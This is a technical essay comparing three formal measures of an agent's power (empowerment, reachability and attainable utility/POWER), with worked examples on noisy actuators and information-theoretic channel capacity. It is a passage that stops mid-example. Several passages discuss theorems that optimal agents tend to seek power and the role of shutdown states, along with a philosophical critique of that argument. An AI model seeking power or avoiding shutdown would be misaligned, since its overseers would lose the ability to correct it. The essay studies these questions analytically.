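# How randomness separates three measures of power: empowerment, reachability and attainable utility

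## The three measures and why they agree when nothing is random

Empowerment, reachability and attainable utility are formal measures of how much an agent can do from its current situation. An agent here is anything that picks actions and so affects what happens next, such as a robot, a chess program or a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Each measure gives a situation a number, and a higher number means more options or more control. None of them requires knowing what the agent wants.

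The three measures come from different lines of research. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single score that could steer an organism or a robot toward good situations, so that nobody would have to design a new score for every task. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Much of the use of reachability and attainable utility has been in AI safety. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues treated a drop in what an agent can still reach as a sign of damage, such as a vase that the agent broke on its way across a room. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues defined power by averaging attainable utility over many goals, then asked whether agents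 with most goals would seek it.

On simple problems, the three measures rank situations in the same order. This agreement depends on the assumption that each action has only one possible result in a given situation.

### A room with N doors

The usual setting for all three measures is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the ways the world can be), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. An agent with that goal tries to spend its time in states with high numbers.

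Suppose an agent stands in a room with N doors, each leading to a different place, such as a kitchen, a garden or a cellar. Action i means "go through door i", and it takes the agent to place i with probability 1. The agent then stays there permanently. The outcome is the state where the agent ends up, so there are N possible outcomes.

A useful measure has to depend on outcomes. Counting actions, which is roughly how mobility works in Othello, seems good enough for the doors here but fails in general. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that different actions can have the same result, and that one action can have different results on different occasions. If two of the doors open onto the same cellar, the extra door gives the agent nothing.

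### Reachability

The plainest way to do that is to count them. Reachability, in this form, is the number of states that the agent can get to with nonzero probability. Turner and colleagues use the corresponding set, the states reachable with positive probability after an action. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained artificial agents to help others by widening the others' choices, and one of their measures of choice is just such a count: the number of states in which the other agent might find itself n steps later. (Other versions of reachability also take account of how likely or how quick the journey is.)

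For the room with N doors, the count is N. It excludes the starting room because the agent cannot stay there. A "stay put" action would add one outcome to the count and raise the other two measures as well.

Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that counting reachable states ignores the probability of reaching each one. This loses no information when doors always work, because the agent can reach every counted state with certainty.

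### Empowerment

Empowerment needs some information theory. Start with entropy, which measures how uncertain a random quantity X is before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Entropy is measured in bits. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of four places, the entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions can locate it. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because the agent's location is easier to guess. If the agent is certain to be in the garden, the entropy is 0.

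Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X)$$

It is the number of bits that X gives away about Y, and it comes out the same with X and Y swapped.

A channel is a table of probabilities that links inputs to outputs. Claude Shannon's theory of communication is about sending messages through such tables, and the room with N doors fits the picture well. Imagine an observer who can see where the agent ends up and nothing else. The agent can signal to the observer by its choice of door. How much it signals depends on how it uses the doors: an agent that always takes door 1 transmits nothing, since the observer knew the outcome beforehand. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best possible habits of use. Klyubin and colleagues defined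 empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's action A to the resulting state S':

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions available in state s. For N doors that always work, choosing each door with equal probability achieves the maximum, so empowerment is log2 N bits.

The original definition of empowerment measures the agent's influence on its own sensors, on the ground that influence the agent can never perceive should not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire but will never know it, though a neurosurgeon might notice. When the agent observes the whole state, influence on its sensors is the same as influence on the state. The distribution p(a) is purely hypothetical. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in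 their survey *Empowerment* that empowerment concerns what the agent could do. An agent that seeks high empowerment has no reason to pick its actions from the maximising distribution.

The definition extends to several steps if A stands for a whole sequence of n actions and S' for the state at the end. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, use this n-step form, and theirs is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to the sequence in advance and does not look at anything along the way. (Closed-loop versions let it react.)

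### Attainable utility and POWER

Attainable utility represents a goal as a reward function R. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect, on average, from state s onward. Reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Since nobody knows the agent's goal, attainable utility averages this value over a distribution of reward functions.

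Turner and colleagues adjust the average twice, and call the result POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of this line of work, explains that power should reflect only the ability to shape future states. If an agent collects reward forever, its total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor in front, (1−γ)/γ, keeps the number finite by converting the total into something like a reward per step.

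Now give every state in the N-door problem a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The best policy goes straight to the place with the highest reward M and stays there. Its value is

$$V^*_R = R(s)+\gamma M+\gamma^2 M+\dots = R(s)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}M$$

Subtract R(s), multiply by (1−γ)/γ, and only M is left. The discount rate has dropped out entirely, and POWER is the expected value of the best of N random rewards. The best one lies below x only if all N do, which happens with probability x^N, so

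$$\mathbb{E}[M]=\int_0^1 (1-x^N)\,dx=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

One door gives 1/2, two doors give 2/3 and three give 3/4. Turner and colleagues get the same three numbers in their small examples.

Part of that score does not come from control. An agent with one door still averages 1/2, and so would an agent whose doors all led to the same place. If we subtract what the agent would average if its actions made no difference, we get its control surplus, which is N/(N+1) − 1/2 for N doors.

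| Doors | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Control surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.889 | 0.389 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.941 | 0.441 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 0.985 | 0.485 |

Every column rises with the number of doors, so all the measures rank rooms identically, but they agree only on the order. Doubling the doors always adds exactly one bit of empowerment, but going from 1 door to 2 adds 0.167 to attainable utility, and going from 8 to 16 adds only 0.052. Attainable utility can't exceed 1 because no reward does. The ranking holds for any reward distribution with some spread, not just the uniform one, as long as the rewards are independent and identically distributed, because the best of N+1 such draws is higher on average than the best of N.

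### Why the rankings match

In a discrete world without noise, empowerment can be proved to match reachability. It equals log2 |𝓡|, where 𝓡 is the set of outcomes the agent can bring about with some action and |𝓡| is the size of that set. Salge and colleagues gave the argument, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) restates it for action sequences of any fixed length.

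1. Each action has exactly one result. Someone who knows the action therefore knows the outcome, and H(S'|A) = 0.
2. It follows that I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A) = H(S'). To maximise the information, the agent only has to make the outcome as unpredictable as it can for an observer who has not seen the action.
3. The outcome always lies in 𝓡, and a quantity with |𝓡| possible values has an entropy of at most log2 |𝓡|. (The logarithm is concave, so the average of log2(1/p) is no larger than the logarithm of the average of 1/p, and that average is |𝓡| when all the outcomes occur.)
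4. The agent can attain this ceiling. For each outcome in 𝓡, select one action that leads to it, and choose among the selected actions with equal probability. The outcome is then uniform over 𝓡, with entropy log2 |𝓡|.

The last step accounts for the redundant door. Suppose two of four doors open onto the cellar. An agent that uses all four equally often reaches the cellar half the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 1.5 bits. If it ignores one of the cellar doors and uses the other three equally often, the entropy rises to log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment is therefore about 1.58 bits, the value for three outcomes, whereas counting the four actions would give 2 bits.

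The gap between the number of action sequences and the number of distinct results is much larger over several steps. In the grid mazes that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Five steps allow 5^5 = 3,125 different action sequences, which would give 11.6 bits of empowerment if each had a different result. On an open grid those sequences end in only 61 different cells, so five-step empowerment is 5.9 bits. The theorem also makes empowerment easier to calculate, because counting the reachable cells replaces the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, an iterative procedure needed to find the channel's capacity when there is noise. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses only deterministic worlds.

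Attainable utility also depends on |𝓡|. If rewards are independent and uniform, the agent gets the best of |𝓡| draws, which averages |𝓡|/(|𝓡|+1). The link is even closer if each state has its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot return to that state later in the episode. Krakovna and colleagues note that attainable utility then generalises their reachability measure. With these one-off rewards, the N-door agent can attain 1 for each of the N places, so the attainable utilities add up to N.

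The agreement can be explained more generally using the agent's attainable set, which contains every probability distribution over outcomes that the agent can produce by choosing at random among its policies. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes POWER and empowerment as two functions of the set of futures an agent can induce. POWER is the average, across reward functions, of the highest expected reward attainable in the set. Empowerment depends on how distinguishable the members of the set are. When doors always work, the attainable set contains every distribution over the N places, so N determines the set except for the places' names. Any sensible measure that ignores names must therefore be a function of N.

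Franzmeyer and colleagues saw this kind of agreement in a small grid world. They let an agent move at random and computed, for each starting cell, the number of states it could occupy three steps later and the entropy of its position then. The two maps looked similar, with high scores away from the walls and the lowest score at a dead end. When moves are deterministic, this entropy is the information term in empowerment, computed without maximising over actions.

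### Disagreements that need no noise

The three measures agree when the agent makes a single choice among final states and the reward distribution treats those states alike. If either condition fails, the measures can disagree even when the outcome of every action is certain.

Time is one source of trouble, because empowerment needs a horizon n and POWER needs a discount rate γ. Klyubin and colleagues treat the horizon as the measure's foresight. On a uniform grid, empowerment grows only logarithmically with n, and it jumps when the horizon becomes long enough to include something new, such as an object the agent can manipulate. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which n-step empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it never converges as n grows. This can happen, for example, if an agent starts at a hub with eight spokes and must return to the hub after each visit to a spoke.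 After an odd number of steps it can be in any of eight places (3 bits), and after an even number it is always back at the hub (0 bits). POWER, by contrast, has a definite limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues also compare two states that each offer two possible next states. From the first, the agent can move to the neighbouring state and stay there. From the second, it can visit the neighbour but has to return on the next step. From either, the agent can be in either of two states at any later time, so reachability is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. POWER is 2/3 for the first state and (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) for the second, where the agent can collect a better reward at the neighbour only every other step. The second value is 0.611 at γ = 1/2 and falls toward 0.583 as γ approaches 1.

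Another of their counterexamples uses two buildings, each with two antechambers and two final rooms. In the first building, each antechamber leads to its own final room. In the second, both antechambers lead to both rooms. After one or more steps in either building, the agent can be in one of two places, so empowerment is again 1 bit at every horizon, and the counts of reachable states match as well. But in the second building the agent can always combine the better antechamber with the better final room, which gives it more POWER. At γ = 1/2 and with uniform rewards, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

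Empowerment can handle this sort of case if the channel's output is the whole path, not just the last state, as Turner and colleagues suggest. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define it that way, and in their deterministic examples empowerment is log2 of the number of distinguishable trajectories. The first building has two such paths and the second has four, so empowerment is 1 bit in the first and 2 bits in the second. Some of the disagreement about time is therefore about which version of empowerment to use, rather than a deep difference between information and reward.

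The reward distribution matters more, because it can make the measures disagree even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose a room has sixteen doors, each leading to a distinguishable broom cupboard. Empowerment is 4 bits. If every goal under consideration values all the cupboards equally, the best cupboard is no better than any other, and attainable utility is 1/2 rather than the 16/17 that independent rewards would give. A room with two doors onto places with independent rewards has only 1 bit of empowerment but an attainable utility of 2/3, so the two measures rank the rooms in opposite orders. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that when the distribution of rewards favours some directions over others, a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give the agent almost no ability to adapt to the rewards that come up. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER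 also depends on the distribution, since the shutdown state has maximal POWER if the only goal in the distribution is to be in that state.

How finely the modeller divides up the world matters for the same reason. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. Under the theorems of Turner and colleagues, most ways of assigning rewards to states would then favour entering Dreamland. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, but Thorstad answers that this gives up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive. That is a fair objection to conclusions about how real agents will behave. Among the measures, it affects reachability and empowerment most, because they increase with every distinguishable state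 the modeller adds, whereas attainable utility increases only if the goals also assign different values to those states.

Even where the measures agree, an agent does not necessarily go to the state with the higher score. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the route to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The detour state can still have higher POWER because POWER averages how much each goal gains, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

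The theorem about empowerment and reachability holds in all these cases, for any horizon and any reward distribution, as long as the outcomes counted are the ones in the channel. Its proof fails at step 1 when actions have random outcomes. If the same door can open onto the kitchen one time and the cellar the next, someone who knows which door the agent chose may still not know where it went. H(S'|A) may then be above zero, and the information in the agent's choice can be less than the entropy of the outcome. Empowerment still cannot exceed log2 |𝓡|, but it reaches that limit only if, for every reachable outcome, the agent has some action that is certain to lead there.

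## Unreliable actuators: actions that sometimes do the wrong thing

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button 1 should take it to the kitchen and button 2 to the garden, but with slip probability e, a press takes it to the other place instead. The agent presses one button once and then stays where it ends up.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, says that an agent has two options if it can "reliably force the world into two states" that it can tell apart. A slip leaves both states available but makes the forcing less reliable, so it is a good first test of how much each measure depends on reliability. Only slip probabilities e up to 1/2 matter here, because above that each button usually produces the other button's result, and the agent can press the other one instead.

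### Two buttons that slip

Reachability is 2 at every slip probability. With perfect buttons, this is because the agent has one button for each place. With any chance of a slip, either button might lead to either place, so removing one button would not change the count. Reachability is still 2 at e = 1/2, when each button is equally likely to lead to either place.

For empowerment, start from I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A). Whichever button the agent presses, it gets the intended place with probability 1 − e and the other with probability e. Someone who knows the button is therefore left with an uncertainty of

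$$h(e)=e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

which is the binary entropy of e. It doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each button, so only H(S') remains to be maximised. Two outcomes can carry at most 1 bit, and the agent attains that by pressing the buttons equally often, since slips in one direction then balance slips in the other. Hence

$$\mathfrak{E}=1-h(e)$$

Information theorists call this table of probabilities the binary symmetric channel, and Roweis (2006), in *Channel Capacity*, derives its capacity in the same way.

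For attainable utility, give each place an independent reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The better of the two averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3. The agent presses the button for the better place and gets there with probability 1 − e:

$$(1-e)\cdot\frac{2}{3}+e\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-2e}{6}$$

If the buttons made no difference, the agent would average 1/2, so the second term is the control surplus.

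| Slip probability | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Control surplus | Surplus, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.919 | 0.663 | 0.163 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.633 | 0.133 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.189 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0 |

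Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, offer a helpful way to read the third column. They describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states the agent can bring about. Two buttons with a 1% slip are worth 2^0.919, or about 1.89 states, and with a 10% slip they are worth about 1.44. The same conversion works for larger problems. One of their examples is a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where each attempt to drive in some direction has a 20% chance of producing a random move instead. Over three steps the taxi has 216 action sequences, but across the situations they plot its empowerment corresponds to only about 5 to 16 effective states. (Some of the shrinkage comes from walls and from different routes to the same cell, and would be there without noise.)

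### Why capacity falls so fast, and then so slowly

A 1% slip reduces the capacity by 8% but the control surplus by only 2%. One press in a hundred takes the agent to the worse place instead of the better one, which loses the full gap in value between them. That gap is twice the surplus, because the surplus compares the better place with the average of the two, so losing it 1% of the time reduces the surplus by 2%.

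A 1% error rate lowers capacity by 8%, for a reason Claude Shannon explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). His example is a transmitter that sends 1,000 binary symbols per second, of which 1% arrive wrong. It conveys 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Shannon also imagined a helper who sees both ends of the line and sends the receiver corrections. The helper only has to report where the errors are, which takes h(0.01) = 0.081 bits per symbol, exactly the amount missing. Slips therefore reduce capacity by the amount of information needed to identify them. Even rare slips reduce it by more than their frequency suggests, because any press could be one.

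Shannon's other argument against the figure of 990 is also a good argument for using the control surplus. If a line is so noisy that its output is independent of its input, half the symbols still arrive correct by luck. Subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second for this line, even though it transmits no information. The attainable utility of 0.5 in the bottom row of the table is also due to luck.

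At the other end of the range the comparison turns around. Near e = 1/2,

$$1-h(e)\approx\frac{(1-2e)^2}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72\,(1-2e)^2$$

whereas the surplus is proportional to 1 − 2e itself. Moving from e = 0.4 to e = 0.45 halves the surplus, from 0.033 to 0.017, and cuts capacity to a quarter, from 0.029 to 0.007 bits.

The shape of h explains both ends of the capacity curve. Before the press, an observer gives each button even odds. After seeing where the agent landed, the observer gives odds of 1 − e to e, and h(e) is the uncertainty that remains. The graph of h rises vertically from zero, so even rare slips create disproportionate uncertainty. At one slip in a thousand, capacity is down by 1.1% and the surplus by 0.2%, and the ratio between the two losses grows without limit as slips get rarer. The graph is flat at its peak, e = 1/2, so shifting the observer's odds from 50–50 to 51–49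 removes almost no uncertainty. Expected reward is linear in probability, so an extra percentage point of success is worth the same at any level of reliability.

The choice of measure can affect which actuator to repair. Cutting the slip probability from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.469 bits of empowerment, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds only 0.029. Both repairs add 0.033 to attainable utility. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gave agents in a simulated ring-shaped world a skill that reduced slips, and their median two-step empowerment rose with every level of the skill. Empowerment also rises as slips decrease under the formula here, and for a single press most of the gain comes from eliminating the last few slips.

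The squared term also appears when an agent acts through a chain of intermediaries. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) studies how well someone could control a distant agent by forcing one agent's vote, when agents influence one another's yes-or-no votes with some noise. It treats the path between the two agents as a binary symmetric channel whose capacity falls as the path gets longer or noisier. In a chain of m identical links, a second slip undoes the first, and the factor 1 − 2e becomes (1 − 2e)^m. With five links and a slip probability of 0.1 at each, the surplus is 0.8^5, or 33% of its maximum, while the capacity is only 0.079 bits, or 8% of its maximum.

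### Failures that show and failures that hide

So far every failure has looked like a success of the other button. Real actuators often fail more openly, as when a motor stalls. Compare two panels, each with two buttons that malfunction 20% of the time:

- On the *stalling* panel, a malfunction does nothing, and the agent stays where it was.
- On the *scrambling* panel, a malfunction sends the agent to the kitchen or the garden at random.

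Attainable utility can't tell them apart. On the stalling panel, the agent gets the better place 80% of the time and otherwise stays put, in a state whose own random reward averages 1/2. That makes 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.633. On the scrambling panel a malfunction also averages 1/2, so the sum is identical. (Half of the random results are the intended ones anyway, which makes this panel the same as a slip of 0.1.)

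Reachability is 2 for both the perfect buttons and the scrambling panel, and 3 for the stalling panel. Stalling raises the plain count because it adds a state that the agent can enter only when a button fails.

Capacity is 0.8 bits for the stalling panel and 0.531 bits for the scrambling panel. Suppose the agent uses both buttons equally, so an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one it pressed. On the stalling panel, the observer ends with no uncertainty 80% of the time and the full bit 20% of the time. That averages 0.2 bits, so 0.8 bits are transmitted. No other mix of presses does better, because the panel always transmits 80% of the entropy of the agent's choice, which is at most 1 bit. On the scrambling panel, every outcome leaves the observer with odds of 9 to 1 about which button was pressed, or 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

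Information theorists call the stalling panel a binary erasure channel. Murray (2010), in *Communication channels and Information*, notes that its corruptions "are obvious", which accounts for the whole difference in capacity between the two panels. An observer of the stalling panel could imitate the scrambling one by tossing a coin at each stall and writing down "kitchen" or "garden". This removes the record of when malfunctions happened and adds no information. Such a step cannot increase capacity, and here it reduces it by 0.269 bits.

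Empowerment falls even though the scrambling panel delivers the intended place more often, 90% of the time against 80%. The gap is wider if we hold the success probability fixed. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person's action brings about the intended one of two goals 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a recognisable failure, so the outcome carries 0.9 bits about the goal. They also calculate that a 90% success rate guarantees 0.531 bits wherever the failures go, which is the capacity with a hidden slip probability of 0.1. Attainable utility differs much less, at 0.650 for the recognisable failure and 0.633 for the hidden one, because a hidden slip lands the agent in the place it wanted less.

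The stalling panel's higher capacity doesn't help an agent that gets only one press, because knowing that the motor stalled doesn't get anyone to the garden. If such an agent wants good outcomes, it should be indifferent between the two panels, provided that staying put is on average as good as anywhere else. Knowing about the stall becomes useful if the agent can respond, most simply by pressing again.

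If no goal ever rewards staying put, attainable utility on the stalling panel drops from 0.633 to 0.533. The control surplus stays at 0.133 (0.533 − 0.4), because an agent whose buttons made no difference would also be affected by the stalls and would average 0.4. So the surplus is 80% of its maximum whatever a stall is worth, and capacity is also at 80%. The two measures fall at the same rate when failures are visible and differ only when failures are hidden.

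### One good button and one bad one

Noise can affect just one of the buttons. Suppose the kitchen button always works, but the garden button works half the time and otherwise leads to the kitchen. This is the Z channel, which Murray illustrates with a worn document: "Ink gets rubbed off, but never added". An agent seen in the garden must have pressed the garden button, but either button could have led it to the kitchen.

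Let q be the probability with which the agent presses the garden button. It ends up in the garden with probability q/2. Only garden presses have an uncertain result, and each of them contributes one full bit of noise, so

$$I(A;S')=h(q/2)-q$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives (1 − q/2)/(q/2) = 4, so q = 2/5. Capacity is h(1/5) − 2/5 = 0.322 bits. An even choice, q = 1/2, gives 0.311 bits, about 3% less. Ji and colleagues use this channel to prove that choosing evenly among a finite set of skills can fall short of capacity.

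The best distribution favors the kitchen button because garden presses add noise. As the garden button gets worse, the best share for the kitchen button rises from 1/2 toward a limit of about 0.63, so even a garden button that almost never works should get about 37% of the presses. It keeps this share because arriving in the garden, though rare, is clear evidence of which button was pressed. These percentages are used to calculate the score and do not predict how the agent will behave, as Salge and colleagues stressed.

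Without the optimisation, the loss can be much larger than 3% when most actions are redundant, like the second cellar door. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the outcome carries only 0.08 bits, compared with a capacity of 1 bit.

With one bad button, attainable utility averages 7/12, or 0.583. Half of all goals favour the kitchen, and an agent with such a goal always gets the better place, worth 2/3 on average. The other half favour the garden, and an agent with one of those goals gets the better place half the time, for an average of 1/2. Two buttons that both slip with probability 0.25 give the same attainable utility, but their capacity is 0.189 bits, well below the 0.322 bits with one bad button.

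The tie is no accident. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the two buttons do their own jobs. Each place is the better one for half of the goals, so attainable utility is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p_1+p_2-1}{6}$$

It depends only on the sum of the two success probabilities, so 1 and 0.5 give the same value as 0.75 and 0.75. Capacity also depends on how reliability is divided between the buttons. If one button is perfect, ending up in the garden proves which button the agent pressed, whereas no outcome proves this if both buttons work with probability 0.75.

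The table below compares the three kinds of failure. Here f is the chance of a malfunction, and in the fourth column only the garden button malfunctions. In each row, all three panels have the same attainable utility, 1/2 + (1 − f)/6. The figures for the one bad button match a table in Roweis, which includes all of them except the one for f = 0.5.

| Chance of malfunction f | Attainable utility, all three | Capacity: both buttons stall | Capacity: one button slips | Capacity: both buttons scramble |
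|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.800 | 0.618 | 0.531 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.407 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.322 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.246 | 0.119 |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 0.029 |

The bottom row shows that capacity vanishes as the square of 1 − f, the chance that a button works, when both buttons scramble, but approaches 0.53(1 − f) when only one does. The quadratic decline therefore comes from symmetric hidden noise and does not occur for every weak actuator. At f = 0.8, the capacities in the last two columns differ by almost a factor of four, although the panels have the same attainable utility.

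A measure based directly on success probabilities ranks these panels in yet another order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Heitzig and Potham's definition of power, which raises the success probability for each goal to an exponent ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham require reliable attainment to count for more than uncertain attainment, so ζ must be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, f = 0.5 and two goals, being in the kitchen and being in the garden, the panel with one bad button scores log2(1 + 0.25) = 0.322, which equals its capacity by coincidence. The scrambling panel scores log2(0.5625 + 0.5625) = 0.170. The stalling panel, which has the highest capacity of the three, comes last with log2(0.25 + 0.25) = −1, because a stall never achieves either goal. Evidently, a visible failure is better than a hidden one only if someone can make use of seeing it.

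### A third button

Shannon worked out a slightly larger example that shows what happens when only some of an agent's actions are confusable. One of three symbols always gets through, and noise can turn the second into the third or the third into the second. As a panel, it has one perfect button and two that slip into each other with probability e. The capacity is

$$\log_2\left(1+\frac{2}{2^{h(e)}}\right)$$

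At e = 0.1 the capacity is 1.290 bits, or 81% of the noiseless log2 3, and to reach it the agent must press the perfect button 41% of the time. Attainable utility is 0.726, compared with 0.750 without noise, so 90% of the surplus remains. Hidden slips again reduce capacity by a larger share than they reduce the surplus.

At e = 1/2 the two faulty buttons are interchangeable, and Shannon observed that the two symbols then act like one. Capacity is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a panel with two perfect buttons, but attainable utility is 0.646, compared with 0.667 for the two perfect buttons. The merged button is a fully distinct option to an observer, who can always tell whether the agent used it. But it is a mediocre option for an agent with a goal, because it leads to either of two places at random, and the average of two rewards is rarely as high as a single reward can be. Reachability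 ranks the faulty panel higher, at 3 against 2.

### What a fraction of a bit means for one press

One can object that capacity is the wrong quantity for an agent that acts only once. Shannon's theorem justifies capacity by showing that a sender can transmit at any rate below it with as few errors as desired, given long messages and the right redundancy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that capacity gets its meaning from repeated uses of the channel. An agent that presses once, with a 10% chance of a slip, has no long message to encode. It gets the place it wants with probability 0.9, and no encoding can turn its 0.531 bits of capacity into a smaller choice that it can make without error.

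*Control Capacity* (2017) addresses the same difficulty in control theory. It studies actuators that apply a control signal unreliably, for instance with randomly varying strength. Its model has no encoder or decoder because it treats the noise as a physical property of the machine. It therefore defines a different capacity, also in bits, based on whether a controller can keep the system stable through such an actuator. The definition has several versions, depending on how strict the stability requirement is. Each bit of this capacity corresponds to something a controller can do with the unreliable actuator. The empowerment of a single noisy press carries no such guarantee, and is better read as a measure of how strongly the outcome depends on the choice.

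## States where chance decides the outcome

If two buttons each slip half the time, the agent has no control over where it goes. The same can happen with any number of outcomes. For example, a spinner could send the agent to one of N places, each with probability 1/N, regardless of what the agent does, and the agent would then stay there. In a corridor with one exit, by comparison, every action leads to the same place.

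### The spinner and the corridor

Reachability is N for the spinner and 1 for the corridor.

Empowerment is 0 for both the corridor and the spinner. In the corridor, every action leads to the same next state, so the agent has no control, as Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt note in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015). On the spinner, H(S') is log2 N bits. Knowing the action doesn't help predict the outcome, so H(S'|A) is also log2 N bits and the difference is 0.

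Attainable utility, averaged over goals, is 1/2 for both the corridor and the spinner. For any particular goal, the corridor's value is the reward of one place, and the spinner's value is the average reward of N places. The agent would also average 1/2 if its actions made no difference, so the control surplus is 0.

Averaging over goals hides how much the value varies from one goal to another. In the corridor, a goal can be worth anything from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29 across goals. On a spinner with 16 places, most goals are worth close to 1/2 because good and bad places cancel out, and the standard deviation is 0.07. The agent's luck therefore depends more on its goal in the corridor, but the agent has no control in either case.

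Some people build spinners on purpose. In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha study mix nodes, relays for anonymous email that collect messages and forward them in a shuffled order. Three messages can arrive in six orders, and a perfect node is equally likely to send them out in any of the six, whatever order they arrived in. Its capacity is zero, which makes it useful because an eavesdropper who watches the messages leave learns nothing about the order in which they arrived.

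### Should mere possibilities count?

Of the three measures, only plain reachability tells the spinner from the corridor. Whether it should depends on what the number is for.

The strongest argument for counting every state that chance could produce is that some of those states are hazards. Lee and Böhme (2023), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, estimate how likely a computer program is to reach a given state, such as a crash. Nobody chooses to crash, but the developer still needs to know that it can happen, and Lee and Böhme warn that an analysis may otherwise declare a program reliable when it contains a reachable error. Similarly, a spinner with one lethal place is not equivalent to a safe corridor. Counting possible states is also practical, because one can often list what might happen without knowing the odds.

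The objection to measuring power by counting reachable states is that an agent may reach them by chance, without being able to choose among them. A speck of dust drifting around a room can end up almost anywhere, but nobody would call it powerful. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) make this point about passive diffusion in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They say empowerment is meant to capture the variety of states an agent can actively generate, not variety due to randomness in the system. Counting also ignores how likely each state is. Lee and Böhme themselves find a yes-or-no answer about reachability too uninformative, so they estimate probabilities instead.

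The hazard argument seems to be a good reason to list the possible states and check for terrible ones, but not to treat a longer list as more power. If someone jams the spinner so that it always stops at place 1, reachability drops from N to 1, yet the agent can do exactly as much as before. An agent rewarded for raising reachability would have a reason to seek out spinners.

### Chance the agent can partly steer

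Most random situations leave the agent some influence. Suppose a travel agency sells two mystery tickets. The first takes the traveller to one of four seaside towns at random, and the second to one of four mountain villages. The traveller could end up in any of eight places, so reachability is 8.

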